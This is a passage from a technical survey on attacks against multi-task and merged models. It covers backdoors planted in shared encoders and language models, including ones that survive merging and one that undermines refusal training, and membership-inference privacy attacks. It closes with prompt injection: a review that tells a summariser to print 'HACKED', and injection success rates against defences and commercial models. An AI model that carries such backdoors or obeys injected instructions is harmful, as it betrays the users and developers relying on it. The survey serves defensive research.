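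Fortier and colleagues suggest that clean training removes a backdoor when the attacker's answer plainly contradicts the recording, as a wrong transcription does. Emotion is more ambiguous, and even the unpoisoned model identified it correctly only 61.2% of the time, so "angry" can remain a plausible answer. If they are right, developers who reuse an encoder should worry most about tasks whose labels are a matter of judgement.

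Even with a clean, frozen encoder, the attack worked 91.0% of the time on both tasks when the connector and language model were trained on poisoned data.

### Side effects on other tasks

A backdoor aimed at one task can disturb tasks that the attacker never considered. In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in four language models, including BERT and GPT-2, and then used the models as encoders for other tasks. In one test, they trained BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with a backdoor that made it classify any review containing the word "Trump" as negative. They then froze BERT and trained a new head on clean data to sort encyclopaedia entries into 14 categories.

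The new classifier put 99.88% of entries with the trigger word into the category "Animal". It put only 6.09% of clean entries there. The researchers measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are the same:

D = Σ P(c) · ln(P(c)/Q(c))

P(c) and Q(c) are the shares of triggered and clean texts, respectively, that fall in category c. Almost all of the result comes from one category, which contributes 0.9988 × ln(0.9988/0.0609), or about 2.79.

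The likely reason is that the encoder had learned to map every text containing the trigger to one region of the representation space. A new head has to assign that region to some category, and its clean training data doesn't determine which. Training only a head also provides less opportunity for repair than training the connector and adapting the language model, as Fortier and colleagues did.

Users may notice side effects like these, but an attacker can use multi-task learning to hide them. Zhang, Shen and colleagues trained the backdoor together with four other tasks in which texts contained the trigger word but kept their correct labels, so the encoder learned to react to the word only in the task under attack. They then tested the encoder on tasks that were not used in training. In one, sorting products in an online shop, the divergence for BERT fell from 0.964 to 0.001, while the backdoor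 still worked on 99.75% of reviews containing the trigger word.

The method did not always work so well. For GPT-2, the divergence on a task about suicidal tweets fell only from 0.61 to 0.44. But a downloaded encoder may still be poisoned even if a user tests it on a few unrelated tasks and sees nothing odd.

### Why filters miss poisoned data

Many defences try to remove poisoned examples before the final training. Activation clustering, one of the simplest, takes the training examples with the same label and splits their representations into two groups. In a poisoned "angry" class, the genuinely angry recordings should form one group and the recordings with the trigger the other. The defender deletes the second group and retrains the model.

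Fortier and colleagues tried this on their four poisoned encoders, and it failed every time. In most cases the recordings split by the speaker's gender. In the attack on age, for example, one group was 98% male, and only 35% of its recordings were poisoned. Deleting that group would have removed many clean recordings and left the training data heavily skewed towards women.

A multi-task encoder has to represent the speaker's gender, age, emotion and words together. Any of these can separate the recordings more strongly than the trigger does, so the largest division in the data may be unrelated to poisoning.

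Four groups worked better than two and isolated the poisoned recordings in all four attacks. The researchers chose four by trial and error, which they could do only because they already knew which recordings were poisoned. More groups also make it harder to tell which one to delete. In the "angry" class, 84% of the recordings in one group were of actors saying "It's eleven o'clock", and a defender could easily mistake such a group for the poison.

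It is unclear from this experiment how much of the effect comes from multi-task learning, because Fortier and colleagues did not apply the same filter to an encoder trained for a single task, and their encoder had already learned general features of speech before they trained it on these tasks. In *The Ripple Effect*, texts with and without the trigger formed clearly separate groups when the encoder had learned its backdoor from a single task. This supports Fortier and colleagues' explanation, but the two studies used different kinds of data and did not compare the same groups of examples.

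Filtering is also difficult for encoders trained without labels. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) reviews attacks on contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to give similar inputs similar representations. It reports that poisoning less than 0.1% of the training data can plant a backdoor that affects several classifiers built on the encoder, and that defences designed for labelled data often fail.

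### Merging models trained by different people

Developers can also build a multi-task model without training the tasks together. In model merging, they take several copies of the same pretrained model, each fine-tuned for a different task, and combine the parameters:

θ_merged = θ_pre + Σ λ_i · (θ_i − θ_pre)

θ_pre stands for the original parameters and θ_i for the parameters after training on task i. The difference between them is called a task vector. The coefficient λ_i sets how much of it to add. A common method uses 0.3 for every task, and simple averaging of n models uses 1/n. Merging needs no training data, so the doorbell's maker could combine a face model from one company with a parcel model from another.

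The small coefficients weaken ordinary backdoors. If the attacker's model contains a change that responds to a trigger, merging with λ = 0.3 keeps only 30% of that change and adds changes from other models. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) tested four existing backdoor attacks by merging six image classifiers, one of them from an attacker. The attacks worked on 89% to 100% of triggered images before merging and on at most 28.3% afterwards. As the coefficient shrank, the representations of the triggered images moved away from the attacker's chosen class and back towards the images' true classes.

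The attacker does not know which coefficient λ the developer will choose, so BadMerging makes the trigger work at both extremes. The attacker first designs a small image patch that already misleads the public pretrained model, which covers λ close to 0. They then fine-tune their own model to respond to the same patch, which covers λ = 1, and train it on mixtures of the two models' representations to cover the values in between.

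When the attacker's task was CIFAR100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, the patch worked on 96.7% to 99.5% of images across five merging methods. With the most common method, the poisoned merged model averaged 76.39% accuracy on clean images across the merged tasks, compared with 76.51% for an unpoisoned one, so ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal the attack.

The attacker can also target a task that someone else contributed. In one test, the attacker supplied only the CIFAR100 model, and an honest contributor supplied a model for traffic signs. The attacker's patch made the merged model classify other signs as stop signs in 92.9% to 99.1% of cases. This works because the models are versions of CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing its representation with the representations of written class names. All contributors leave CLIP's text encoder unchanged, so "stop sign"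 has the same representation in every model. The attacker needed five photographs of the target class but no other data from the task.

Part of the weakness was already in the public model. The patch fooled a merged model on 96.4% of CIFAR100 images even though the attacker had contributed nothing to that model. Adding an unpoisoned CIFAR100 model lowered this rate to 18.2%, while adding the attacker's version raised it to 98.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning largely repaired the weakness, but the attacker's fine-tuning preserved it. Checking the contributed models for a planted pattern may therefore miss a weakness they all inherited from the public model.

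### How well merging defences work

Zhang, Chi and colleagues tested defences that search for hidden triggers, prune suspicious parts of a network or filter inputs, and found that none worked well enough. For example, Neural Cleanse flags models with an anomaly score above 2, but their backdoored models scored about 1.2 on average.

Other work suggests that ordinary backdoors do not always fade. In *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) merged four clean models with two that had been backdoored using an existing attack made for vision transformers. With the most accurate merging method, the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time on the two backdoored tasks and more than 35% of the time across all six. The attack also became more successful on tasks whose own models were clean. These rates may be higher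 than those in BadMerging because the attack was different or because two of the six models were poisoned, whereas BadMerging had one poisoned model.

Their defence, Defense-Aware Merging, creates an artificial disturbance for each task to stand in for the unknown trigger. It finds parameters that are highly sensitive to the disturbance and resets them to their pretrained values, while a second procedure tries to preserve accuracy. This reduced the attack success rate by 2 to 10 percentage points and lowered accuracy by about 1%. An attack that works 70% of the time would still work 60% of the time after a 10-point reduction, so the backdoor would remain very useful to the attacker.

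In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) treat a backdoor as another task vector, which they calculate by subtracting the parameters of a clean fine-tuned model from those of a backdoored model trained for the same task. Most of their tests average ten models for one task, one of them backdoored. In this setting, BadMerging succeeded 27.3% of the time on CIFAR100 and 84.0% on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Zhang, Chi and colleagues had reported more than 90% when merging models for a single task, so averaging with clean models can weaken their attack more than they found.

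Pawlak and colleagues then strengthened the attack by combining several backdoor vectors and keeping only the parameters that all of them changed in the same direction. The success rates rose to 97.2% on CIFAR100 and 99.99% on ImageNet100.

The same arithmetic can also be used for defence. The developer plants a simple backdoor, such as one triggered by a white square, calculates its vector, and subtracts it from the merged model. Different backdoors change the parameters in partly similar ways, so subtracting a known one can weaken another that the developer has never seen. On ImageNet100, this cut BadMerging's success rate from 84.0% to 66.8%. Against the stronger attack, the rate only fell from 99.99% to 99.83%. Neither this defence nor Defense-Aware Merging makes it safe to merge a model from an untrusted source.

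*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025 that extend the threat to language models. Merge Hijacking plants a backdoor in one model, and the backdoor survives merging. MergeBackdoor spreads its backdoor over several models that are harmless separately and become dangerous only when a developer merges them. Testing each of these models on its own would find nothing, much as testing a model before it is compressed to fit a device would miss a backdoor that appears only after compression.

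MergeBackdoor requires the attacker to control all the models, which limits its use in practice. The 2026 paper studies the more realistic case in which the attacker controls only one model. That model seems safe until someone merges it with models the attacker has never seen.

*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) points out another weakness of the earlier attacks. They depend on visible patches or particular words that defenders can look for in the inputs. The paper's own attack, TrojanMerge, plants components in language models so that each model seems safe on its own, but merging them undermines their training to refuse harmful requests. Developers who merge models from outside therefore need to repeat their safety tests on the merged model. Passing those tests would still not rule out a backdoor whose trigger the tests do not contain.

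In the speech study, training the rest of the system on clean data erased the backdoors for transcription, gender and age. A developer who merges models only to avoid the cost of training also misses this chance to remove backdoors.

### Poisoning data to protect it

People can use the same techniques to keep others from training useful models on their data. Someone who publishes photographs can make changes too small to see, so that a model trained on the photographs performs poorly on clean images. Researchers call such photographs unlearnable examples. Most earlier methods were designed for single-task models, but one photograph of a face can serve many tasks. Each face in the CelebA dataset, for instance, is labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, and protecting only one would leave the other 39 usable.

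*MTL-UE* (2025) presents the first general method for protecting data with several labels. It changes the images so that those with the same label have similar representations and those with different labels have clearly different ones, both within each task and across tasks. A model trained on these images can then learn the added patterns instead of the faces, so it does badly when the patterns are missing. The method consistently outperformed earlier ones on four datasets, with five types of network and five ways of weighting the tasks.

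## What a shared encoder reveals about its training data

An encoder can retain traces of its training data. An attacker who runs the encoder on a few photographs of someone may be able to tell whether it was trained on that person's data. If the training data came from a clinic, this could reveal that the person was a patient there.

### Why sharing only the encoder seemed private

Suppose the doorbell maker trains a face recogniser on photographs from thousands of households. Each household has its own visitors, so it gets its own head and counts as one task. With federated learning, the photographs and heads can stay in each home, and the households share only the encoder.

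This seems to protect them well. The encoder should learn what every household needs, such as how to tell one face from another, and leave the details of each household to its task-specific head. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (Abascal, Berrios and colleagues, 2025) describes the encoder as the smallest unit of information that the participants have to share. It cites earlier work in which sharing only the encoder improved results for several parties training together.

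However, each household's photographs shift the shared parameters a little. Attackers had already used such traces to detect whether a single record was in the training data. One 2021 attack compared an encoder's embeddings of rotated and mirrored copies of an image. These embeddings tended to be more similar if the encoder had been trained on the image.

Such attacks answer yes-or-no questions about the training data, unlike attacks that reconstruct the image a user is currently sending to a server.

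### The task-inference game

Abascal and colleagues ask whether an attacker can detect a whole task, such as one household. They define success through a game between a challenger, who trains the model, and an attacker:

1. The challenger draws T tasks from a population and trains an encoder on them, with one head per task.
2. The challenger tosses a coin to decide whether to pick one of these T tasks or draw a new one from the same population.
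3. The attacker receives a few samples from the chosen task, runs them through the encoder and sees their embeddings.
4. The attacker guesses whether the task was one of the original T.

A strong attacker receives samples that the challenger used in training, while a weak attacker receives new samples from the same task, such as new street photographs of a visitor. Neither attacker sees the heads or the encoder's parameters, and neither trains other models for comparison, which many membership inference attacks require.

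If each task has only one record, the game becomes ordinary membership inference. If a task is a topic, the attacker learns whether the developer trained the model to recognise that topic.

The attacker needs embeddings, which a cloud service that returns only names doesn't provide. If the encoder is in the doorbell, anyone who can extract it can compute embeddings for as many photographs as they like.

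### Tracing a task in an average

Abascal and colleagues explain why the attack can work by analysing a much simpler system, in which training means taking an average. Each task has a mean μ_i, a list of d numbers drawn from a normal distribution with centre μ̄ and variance σ̄² in each coordinate. Each task supplies N records that scatter around μ_i with variance σ². The developer publishes μ̂, the average of all the records, in place of an encoder.

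The attacker averages k records from the task in question to get μ_B. They then check whether μ_B and μ̂ differ from μ̄, which the analysis assumes they know, in the same direction:

z = ⟨μ̂ − μ̄, μ_B − μ̄⟩

If the task took no part in training, the two differences are independent and z is 0 on average. If it did take part, μ_B contains the task's own deviation from the centre, μ_i − μ̄, and μ̂ contains 1/T of it. This adds σ̄²/T to the expected product in each coordinate. A strong attacker's records also contribute their random scatter to μ̂, which adds another σ²/(NT). Summing over the d coordinates gives:

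- strong attacker: E[z] = (d/T)(σ̄² + σ²/N)
- weak attacker: E[z] = (d/T)σ̄²
- absent task: E[z] = 0

With d = T = 256, N = 8 and both variances equal to 1, the expected score is 1.125 for the strong attacker and 1 for the weak one. But individual scores vary a lot. For an absent task, the variance of z is (d/T)(σ̄² + σ²/N)(σ̄² + σ²/k). With k = 4, that is 1.125 × 1.25, or about 1.41, so the standard deviation is about 1.19. If each attacker sets a threshold that only 1% of absent tasks exceed, the strong attacker detects roughly 8% of the tasks that took part, and the weak attacker roughly 7%.

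Tracing a single record is harder than tracing a task. An attacker may know that a person took part and want to find out whether a particular photograph was used. All photographs of that person share the same task deviation, so only the scatter term helps, and it contributes 0.125 instead of 1.125. A task is easier to trace because its N records all shift the average in the same direction. The attacker can also average several samples to reduce the noise.

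Each task becomes harder to detect as the number of tasks, T, grows. The expected score, measured in standard deviations, is proportional to √(d/T), so 100 times as many households would cut it to a tenth.

### Two attacks on real encoders

Both attacks on neural networks work because the embeddings of samples from the same task are related to each other, and training changes that relationship.

The first attack measures the variance of each coordinate across the embeddings, averages these variances, and compares the average with a threshold. Whether tasks from the training data have a larger or smaller variance than absent ones depends on the model. Their variance was larger in the image models, but the language models did not follow the same pattern. An attacker without known examples might not know which side of the threshold indicates that a task was in the training data.

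In the second attack, the attacker first rescales the embeddings so that no direction dominates, a step called whitening. The attacker then takes the inner product of every pair of embeddings, ignores the sign, and averages the results. In the experiments, whitening used embeddings from all the other tasks, so the attacker had more data than the few samples from the target. Tasks from the training data consistently fell on the same side of the threshold in all the experiments.

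Abascal and colleagues trained an image encoder on 256 people from CelebA, with 22 photographs each. Each person was a task, and each head detected facial attributes. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of people absent from the training data, the variance attack detected 61.2% of the people in it with the strong attacker, but only 2.9% with the weak one. They also trained a language encoder on posts by 128 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. On that encoder, the inner product attack detected 98.5% of users with the strong attacker and 8.2% with the weak one.

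Random guessing would detect 1% of the people in the training data at this threshold, so the weak CelebA attack works, but not well enough to identify many people reliably. If 100 of 10,000 people were in the training data, either attack would wrongly flag 99 of the other 9,900. The CelebA attack would correctly flag about three people, so about 97% of its positive answers would be wrong. Even the strong Stack Overflow attack would be right in only about half of its positive answers.

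The strong attack can still be realistic. Posts on Stack Overflow are public, so an attacker can collect the ones a developer probably used.

The experiments also somewhat exaggerate the gap between the attackers, because the strong one always received twice as many samples, for instance eight photographs instead of four. In the averaging model, more samples reduce the variance of the score.

### People and topics

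The table shows how often the inner product attack was right when the attacker guessed that the highest-scoring half of the tasks were in the training data. Half of the tasks actually were, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. FEMNIST is a collection of handwritten characters sorted by writer.

| Dataset | Each task is | Strong attacker | Weak attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | a person | 80.0% | 52.4% |
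| FEMNIST | a writer | 61.1% | 53.2% |
| Stack Overflow | a user | 98.7% | 58.2% |
| CelebA | a facial attribute | 68.9% | 52.5% |
| Stack Overflow | a topic | 87.0% | 85.9% |

The gap between training examples and new ones almost disappears for Stack Overflow topics. When each task is a person, all the heads solve similar problems, and the encoder does not need to identify the person. Much of what it retains about them comes from memorising particular examples, so a new photograph of them reveals little. For a topic such as Python, the encoder has to make posts about Python stand out for the head to detect them, so a new post stands out about as much as one from the training data.

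The amount of data may also matter. Each topic had 1,024 posts, and the strong attacker's advantage in the averaging model, σ²/N, is close to zero when N is that large. But neither explanation explains the facial attribute results. Those attributes also define the labels and had at least 1,024 images each, yet the weak attacker did little better than chance.

When each task is a person, the weak attack is not always much worse than the strong one. Papernotes' *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning*, a machine-written summary of the paper's 2026 conference version, describes an additional test on a text generator adapted to individual Reddit users. At a 1% false-positive rate, the strong attacker reportedly detected 19.7% of users and the weak one 19.0%. If the summary is accurate, an attacker with fresh samples from a person can detect that person almost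 as well as one with the training data.

Both attackers were more successful on Stack Overflow the more the model's performance on users from the training data exceeded its performance on outsiders. This held for the weak attacker even though the model had never seen the posts that attacker used, which suggests that the model had learned something about the users as well as memorising their posts.

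### Does sharing an encoder increase leakage?

None of these experiments compares a shared encoder with separate models, but Yan, Yan and colleagues (2023) did so in *MTL-Leak*. They tested six multi-task architectures on two datasets and found multi-task models more vulnerable than single-task models to both membership inference and model extraction. The number of tasks and the complexity of the training data strongly affected the results. They attribute the greater vulnerability to multi-task models extracting more sensitive information and learning it in a correlated way.

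This difference is hard to attribute to sharing itself, because a model with three heads has learned three labels for each photograph and returns three answers to each query. This gives an attacker more evidence of membership and more labels for training a copy, even if the tasks share no layers. A developer who needs all three answers would otherwise have to deploy three single-task models. A fair test of sharing would therefore compare the three-headed model with those three models attacked together, with all the models about equally accurate.

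Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability*, came closer to such a test and found the opposite. They used UTKFace, a set of over 23,000 face photographs, to train one model with a shared encoder that estimated a person's age, gender and race, and three separate models for the same tasks. The attacker trained imitation models on similar photographs, recorded their errors and confidence, and then trained a classifier on these records to tell which photographs had been used in training.

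The table shows the area under the ROC curve, on which random guessing scores 0.5.

| Outputs the attacker used | Shared encoder | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.778 | 0.789 |
| Gender | 0.494 | 0.688 |
| Race | 0.529 | 0.844 |
| All three | 0.799 | 0.960 |

The shared model leaked less, but it was also less accurate. It classified race with 62.49% accuracy, compared with 75.40% for the separate model, and gender with 80.89%, compared with 87.51%. The shared and separate models had almost equal errors on age (7.30 and 7.22 years), and they leaked almost the same amount about it. The shared model may have leaked less only because it learned gender and race less well. If so, a better-trained shared model might lose much of its advantage.

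There is also a theoretical reason to expect separate models to leak more in combination. Huang and colleagues estimate how much an attacker gains from combining k models. If every model leaks equally and each pair of leaks has correlation ρ, their formula reduces to:

α = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For three models, α is 3 if their leaks are uncorrelated and 1.5 if the correlation is 0.5. α is the inverse of the factor for averaged gradients in attacks on all tasks at once. Tasks that share an encoder probably memorise examples in more similar ways, so an attacker should learn less from each extra output.

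The evidence for the formula is weaker than it looks. In a test on CelebA, adding a model that detects big noses to one that detects gender raised the attack's score by 0.158, the largest gain of six pairings. But the attack scored 0.521 on the gender model alone, 0.649 on the nose model alone, and about 0.68 on the pair, so most of the gain came from adding a model that already leaked more.

A cloud provider could withhold the confidence scores and return only the final answers, but this did not stop the attack on separate models. Huang and colleagues still reached 0.775 by sending 30 slightly altered copies of each photograph and checking whether the answers changed.

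### Differential privacy for a whole user

Differential privacy limits how much one part of the training data can affect the result of training. Abascal, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data*, give the standard definition. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets X and X′ that differ in at most one record and every set E of possible models:

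Pr[M(X) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) ∈ E] + δ

For user-level privacy, X and X′ differ in everything that one user contributed. When each user is a task, this is also task-level privacy.

The definition limits task inference. Let E be the set of models for which the attacker answers "present". The left side is then the attacker's true-positive rate, and the probability on the right is the false-positive rate. If the false-positive rate is 1% and δ is negligible, the attacker can detect a user with probability at most 2.7% for ε = 1, 7.4% for ε = 2 and 54.6% for ε = 4. When ε is above about 4.6, the limit exceeds 100% and no longer constrains the attacker at this false-positive rate.

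A privacy guarantee for single records is much weaker for a user who has many of them. If δ = 0, a guarantee of ε for each record becomes mε for a user with m records. Someone with 22 photographs and ε = 0.5 for each has a user-level ε of 11, which is far too high to rule out the attack.

The unit of data that differential privacy protects varies between systems. According to *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), the language model VaultGemma's training protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, while the paper's own experiments protect individual documents. Neither guarantee would fully protect a person who wrote a hundred documents.

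DP-SGD, the usual method for training with differential privacy, clips each record's gradient to a maximum length and adds random noise to the sum. User-level versions limit each user's whole contribution instead. Clipping without noise does not guarantee differential privacy, and Abascal and colleagues found that their attacks worked on models trained with clipped gradients. They suggest user-level differential privacy as a defence but did not test it.

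Personalised models raise a further problem because each household's head has to depend heavily on that household's photographs. *Private Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Wu and Smith, 2023) uses a relaxed definition of privacy called billboard privacy, in which the server publishes information that satisfies differential privacy and each user combines it with their own data. *Privacy in Metalearning and Multitask Learning* (Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues, 2025) classifies the possible privacy definitions for personalised learning, in which one person's model can depend on other people's data.

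### The cost in accuracy

Noise that hides a user also makes the model less accurate. In the averaging model, if the developer adds enough noise to double the error of the published average, the attacker's expected score, measured in standard deviations, falls by half. With more users, the developer can average out more of the noise.

Huang and colleagues measured the cost for three separate UTKFace models, using a small network and protecting single records.

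| Protection | Race accuracy | Gender accuracy | Age error (years) | Score of the combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.58% | 89.16% | 7.47 | 0.879 |
| ε = 635.2 | 71.98% | 86.71% | 8.72 | 0.550 |
| ε = 22.7 | 67.00% | 86.03% | 10.20 | 0.519 |

The noise almost completely stopped the attack, but both values of ε are too large to give a useful guarantee, so a better attack might still succeed. Protecting all of a user's data would generally require more noise, which would probably reduce performance more than these figures show.

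Sharing an encoder can reduce the total privacy loss. When a developer releases several models trained on the same data, their privacy losses add up, so three models with ε = 1 can have a combined ε of 3. A single model trained jointly on all three tasks can protect each record with a total ε of 1, provided the developer clips the combined gradient from all of that record's labels.

Training a large model privately from scratch takes a lot of computation and lowers accuracy. *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) lists an accuracy of 32.4% for DP-SGD on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with ε = 8 and four days of training on 32 high-end processors. Similar networks usually reach about 76% without privacy. Private fine-tuning is much more successful. The paper's own method reached 83.6% on CIFAR-100, also with ε = 8, starting from an encoder trained on ImageNet without privacy.

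The developers of the SwiftKey phone keyboard use a similar approach. They train a language model on general data, then fine-tune it on typing data with differential privacy. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025) reports a target ε of 14 and some loss of performance.

Private fine-tuning does not protect people whose data trained the original encoder. In *TMI!*, Abascal, Wu and colleagues detected pretraining records by querying only the fine-tuned model, in some cases even when the fine-tuning was differentially private. They also warn that the privacy guarantee may fail for someone whose record appears in both the pretraining and fine-tuning data. If the doorbell maker privately fine-tunes a public face encoder, a customer whose photograph was also used to train that encoder may have less protection than the stated ε implies.

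## Prompt injection in single-purpose and general-purpose language models

A multi-task image model has a head for each task, and its developer decides which heads exist. A general-purpose language model summarises, translates and answers questions with the same parameters and no task-specific heads, and the text it receives determines which task it performs. Anyone who can add text to the input may therefore be able to change the task.

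Language models acquire this flexibility in two stages. Developers first train a base model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. They then fine-tune it on instructions paired with good responses, a step called instruction tuning. An application built on the resulting model M usually sends it the developer's instruction P and some data D as one piece of text, so the output is M(P + D). Developers can put a marker between the two parts, but the model does not reliably treat everything after the marker as data.

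Prompt injection exploits this weakness. The attacker controls only D and places an instruction in it, and the attack succeeds if the model follows it. Unlike a jailbreak, in which the user tries to get around the provider's rules, a prompt injection can occur when both the user and the developer are honest, because the attacker may be a stranger whose web page or email the model processes.

### An instruction inside a review

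*Jatmo* (Piet, Alrashed et al., 2023) gives the example of a shop that asks a model to summarize all the reviews of a product in one paragraph. An attacker posts a review containing a fake summary, as if the model had already finished, followed by a new task telling it to print "HACKED". The model prints "HACKED". A competitor could use the same trick to make the shop's page report that every customer hated the product, just by posting a review.

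Filters that look for suspicious phrases do not solve prompt injection, because an attacker can reword, translate or encode the instruction. Database programmers solved a similar problem, in which attackers hid commands in web forms, by sending commands and data to the database separately. Piet and colleagues wanted the same separation for language models.

### The Jatmo experiment

Their solution was to remove the instruction from the input altogether. A Jatmo model F does one task and receives only the data, so the application computes F(D). To make one, the developer:

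1. collects example inputs for the task, such as sets of reviews;
2. gives each one to an instruction-tuned "teacher" model, together with the instruction, and records the output;
3. fine-tunes a base model on the inputs and outputs, leaving out the instruction.

The teacher is vulnerable to prompt injection, but it only processes inputs that the developer trusts. The base model has had no instruction tuning, so it should treat a command in a review as more text to summarise.

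Piet and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo as the teacher and davinci-002, an OpenAI base model, as the student. They built models for seven tasks, including translation, summarising news and detecting toxic comments, with at most 400 training examples each. They attacked each model with thirteen injections. Ten came from a public hacking competition and were chosen because they worked well against GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the researchers wrote the other three for the task. They placed every injection at the start, the end and a random point in the middle of the input.

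The best injections succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-3.5-Turbo and less than 0.5% of the time against the Jatmo models. The highest rate against any Jatmo model was 2%, for injections at the end of a set of reviews. An attack counted as a success only if the model printed "HACKED" and nothing else, but this strict rule seems to have missed few successes. When the researchers checked 3,900 outputs of the news model by hand, they found four partial successes.

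The Jatmo models' output was at most 2% worse than GPT-3.5-Turbo's, although GPT-3.5-Turbo graded the output on the four writing tasks. Developers without training data could use GPT-4 to generate the inputs. When GPT-4 had one real example as a guide, the resulting models reached 96% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's quality.

### Narrow training or missing instruction tuning?

Unlike GPT-3.5-Turbo, the Jatmo models were trained for one task and had no instruction tuning. Piet and colleagues expected the lack of instruction tuning to matter more, and predicted that fine-tuning an instruction-tuned model on one task would not prevent the attacks.

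A later experiment fits this prediction. Suri and McCrae (2025), in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, fine-tuned three small base models and GPT-3.5-Turbo to summarise reviews of beauty products. They attacked each model with 144 injections, half telling it to add a word to the summary and half asking for the current date. All 144 worked on GPT-3.5-Turbo, despite its fine-tuning on the same narrow task. The success rates against the base models were 9.7%, 11.1% and 25.0%. GPT-3.5-Turbo is also much larger, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning.

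These rates are far above the 0.5% originally reported for Jatmo. Suri and McCrae suggest that base models learn to follow some commands because their training text includes tutorials and programming forums. Injections that mixed languages or mentioned code were especially likely to work.

They also conclude that models that write better summaries are easier to hijack, but the evidence is weak. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the highest quality score, but it had also written the reference summaries used for scoring. The best of the other three models, all small, was the most vulnerable of the three, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

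### What a narrow model still gets wrong

Jatmo cannot stop an attacker from misleading a summariser with false claims, because claims in reviews are the data the model is supposed to use. If the attacker's review contains no instruction but falsely says that a blender caught fire, a summariser that works perfectly will warn customers about fires. Piet and colleagues also exclude adversarial examples, so an attacker might find odd strings of text that distort a summary without giving an order.

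The method also requires a new model for every instruction. That may suit a shop that uses a model only to summarise reviews, but not a chatbot whose users ask something different each time.

### Teaching a general model to ignore instructions in data

Other researchers have tried to keep the general-purpose model and teach it which instructions to follow. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) separate the instruction from the data with special markers, and a filter removes any such markers from the data itself. They also fine-tune the model on examples in which the data contains extra instructions and the correct response ignores them. These changes cut the success rate of hand-written attacks to below 2%. An attack that uses the model's gradients to optimise the injected text still worked 58% of the time on Llama, an open model, down from 97%.

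StruQ teaches the model what to answer but never shows it a wrong answer. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, added the wrong answers. For each input x that contains an injection, training uses a response y⁺ to the developer's instruction and a response y⁻ to the injected one, and minimises:

−ln σ( β · [ ln(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − ln(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the model before training, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The loss falls when y⁺ becomes more likely, or y⁻ less likely, than it was before training. SecAlign reduced the success rate of hand-written attacks to 0% and that of most optimised attacks to below 10%.

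Research published in 2025 challenged both results. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that both methods make the model somewhat less useful, contrary to the original papers. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports new white-box attacks that succeeded up to 70% of the time. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, showed that adaptive attacks, which target the particular defence in use, bypass published defences against both prompt injection and jailbreaks.

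### Feedback on each word

In *SecOPD*, a successor to SecAlign, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) argue that the earlier methods fail partly because they score each response as a whole. A model might explain biodiversity correctly, as asked, but then add an irrelevant sentence about winter because of an instruction in the text. A single score cannot show which part of that response is bad.

SecOPD scores every token, a word or part of a word. The model responds to an input with an injection, and a frozen copy of the original model then calculates how likely each token of that response would be if the injection were absent. The feedback for token z_t is:

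A_t = ln π₀(z_t | clean input, earlier tokens) − ln π(z_t | attacked input, earlier tokens)

If the model gives "winter" a probability of 0.5 and the copy gives it 0.001, A_t is ln(0.002), or about −6.2, and training makes the word much less likely. For words that belong in the explanation of biodiversity, the two probabilities are similar and A_t is close to zero.

Peng and colleagues used several methods to train versions of the open model Qwen3.6-27B. They attacked these versions with fixed injections and with PISmith, which trains a separate attacker model against each defence. The table includes their version of GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that gives each response one score.

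| Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of PISmith within ten tries | Average score on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 97.9% | 88.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign, an improved SecAlign | 28.9% | 94.0% | 88.5% |
| GRPO | 15.0% | 61.2% | 83.1% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 9.0% | 88.1% |

Meta-SecAlign stopped most of the fixed attacks but almost none of the adaptive ones. SecOPD seemed to stop both without making the model less useful.

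A month later, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, attacked the same SecOPD model with a stronger attacker that had never trained against it. The attacker succeeded 49.0% of the time on the first try and 87.1% within ten tries. These tests used agents, which are models that act through tools such as email or a code repository, whereas the 9.0% came from written answers. The change of setting probably explains little of the difference, because a fixed attack worked only 3.6% of the time in the same agent tests.

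A low success rate can therefore mean that the attacker failed to learn, not that the defence works. PISmith trains on its own successes, so it has nothing to learn from if its first attempts all fail. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes another defence, reports that PISmith never received a reward against most of the models tested. The paper does not count those runs as evidence of robustness and calls resistance to adaptive attacks an open question.

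### Current general models

Yin and colleagues also tested commercial models on AgentDyn, a set of 560 injection tests involving shopping, code repositories and everyday errands. Attackers trained with older methods had a 0% success rate against both GPT-5.6 models reported.

| Model | Had the attacker trained against it? | Success on one try | Success within ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Yes | 69.6% | 93.8% |
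| GPT-5.6 Terra | Yes | 18.3% | 45.0% |
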